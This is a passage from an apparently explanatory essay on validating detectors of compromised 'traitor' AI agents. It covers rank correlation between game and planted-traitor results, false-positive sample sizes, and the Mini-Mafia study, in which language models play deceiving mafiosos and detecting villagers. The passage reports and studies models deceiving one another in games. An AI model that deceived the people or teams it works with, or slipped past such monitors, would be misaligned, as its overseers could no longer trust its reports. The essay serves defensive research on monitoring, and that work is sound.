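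A validation study could test directly whether results in games predict results elsewhere. Researchers would take about ten detectors, including a crude one that only counts suspicious words, and fix all their settings using the game. They would rank them by the share of traitors caught at a low false-positive rate, then run them unchanged in planted-traitor tests and rank them again. Spearman's rank correlation measures the agreement:

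ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of detectors and d is the difference between a detector's two ranks. A value of 1 means the two rankings match, 0 means they have no relationship, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other. Three or four detectors would be too few, since even four would fall into the same order by chance one time in 24.

The study should use several planted-traitor tests because they don't always agree, as the conflicting results for INFA-Guard and G-Safeguard showed. If two of these tests correlate at only 0.6, a game shouldn't be expected to predict either one much better. Repeating the study with each modified game would also show which changes are worth making, since a useful change should raise the correlation between game and test scores.

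Even perfect agreement in ranking wouldn't tell an operator how many false alarms to expect. These invented false-positive rates show why:

| Detector | In the game | In working teams |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | 12% |
| B | 2% | 20% |
| C | 4% | 31% |
| D | 8% | 45% |

The detectors rank in the same order in both settings, so ρ is 1. But a company with 9,990 honest agents that relied on detector A's result in the game would expect about 100 false alarms and get about 1,200. Rankings don't measure the size of the errors, so they can stay the same even when every detector does worse in the new setting. They can help researchers choose which detector to develop further, but an operator deciding whether to use one needs error rates measured on the kind of work its own agents do.

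### How many clean runs are enough?

Measuring a very low false-positive rate takes a lot of honest agents. Suppose a detector wrongly flags an honest agent with probability p on each run. The chance of no false alarms in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 0.1% and n = 3,000:

0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

A detector with a false-positive rate of 0.1% has only about a 5% chance of completing 3,000 clean runs without a false alarm, and one with a higher rate has even less chance. If there are no false alarms in 3,000 clean runs, researchers can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 0.1%. With 300 clean runs and no false alarms, they could say only that it is below about 1%. If there were one false alarm, they would need about 4,700 clean runs, rather than 3,000, to establish the 0.1% bound.

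The company with ten compromised agents among 10,000 needs a false-alarm rate of about 0.09% for half of its alarms to be right, and even zero false alarms in 3,000 runs is not quite enough to show that a detector meets that rate. Catch rates take fewer runs to estimate. If a detector catches 90 of 100 planted traitors, its true catch rate is probably between 83% and 94%.

The runs also have to be independent. Seven honest agents in one team read the same messages, so 430 teams contain about 3,000 honest agents but provide fewer than 3,000 independent tests. Curvo's games took about ten minutes and 500,000 tokens each. If each run had to be a separate game, 3,000 runs would use about 1.5 billion tokens and take about three weeks if run one after another.

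### The case for simple games

Every added feature makes a game harder to control and its results harder to interpret. When Ahn and colleagues limited impostors to what they could see for themselves, the impostors killed nobody in ten games. The researchers had to give all players a map showing where the others had last been, which made the game playable but less realistic.

Costa and Vicente (2025), in *Deceive, Detect, and Disclose*, deliberately went the other way, "trading realism for identifiability". In their Mini-Mafia, a mafioso kills one of two villagers, and a detective always learns who the mafioso is. The three survivors talk for two rounds and vote once. If p is the mafioso's chance of winning, then:

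ln(p/(1 − p)) = v × (m − d)

Here m is the mafioso's skill at deceiving, d is the detective's skill at revealing the truth, and v is how strongly the villager responds to the difference between them. If d is one point higher than m and v is 1, the mafioso wins 27% of the time. If v is 2, this falls to 12%. If v is 0, the villager is guessing and the mafioso wins half the time.

Costa and Vicente fitted the formula to 14,000 games among ten models. On model combinations left out of the fitting, its prediction error was 77% lower than the error from always predicting 50%. They could also measure small effects, such as a seven-point advantage for detectives who speak last. Such an effect would be very hard to isolate in a game with changing membership, accidents and adaptive traitors.

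But a clean measurement can be hard to apply elsewhere. As the villager, Grok 3 Mini voted correctly 86% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4 only 51%. In one game, Sonnet 4 questioned the detective for making "a very bold claim" so early, then voted against them. This was a mistake because Mini-Mafia always has a detective who knows the answer. The same wariness could be useful in an AI team where most accusations are false, especially since models tend to believe accusers they trust.

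This is a good argument against putting all six changes into one game, but not against testing them separately. Testing every combination would take 64 versions of a game, while adding one change at a time takes seven, including the original. Abstention, random numbers of traitors and hidden role labels also add little work, because the program still records who is guilty. Honest mistakes may have to be part of every version, including the original, because a game with no traitor and no accidents would give the players nothing to explain.
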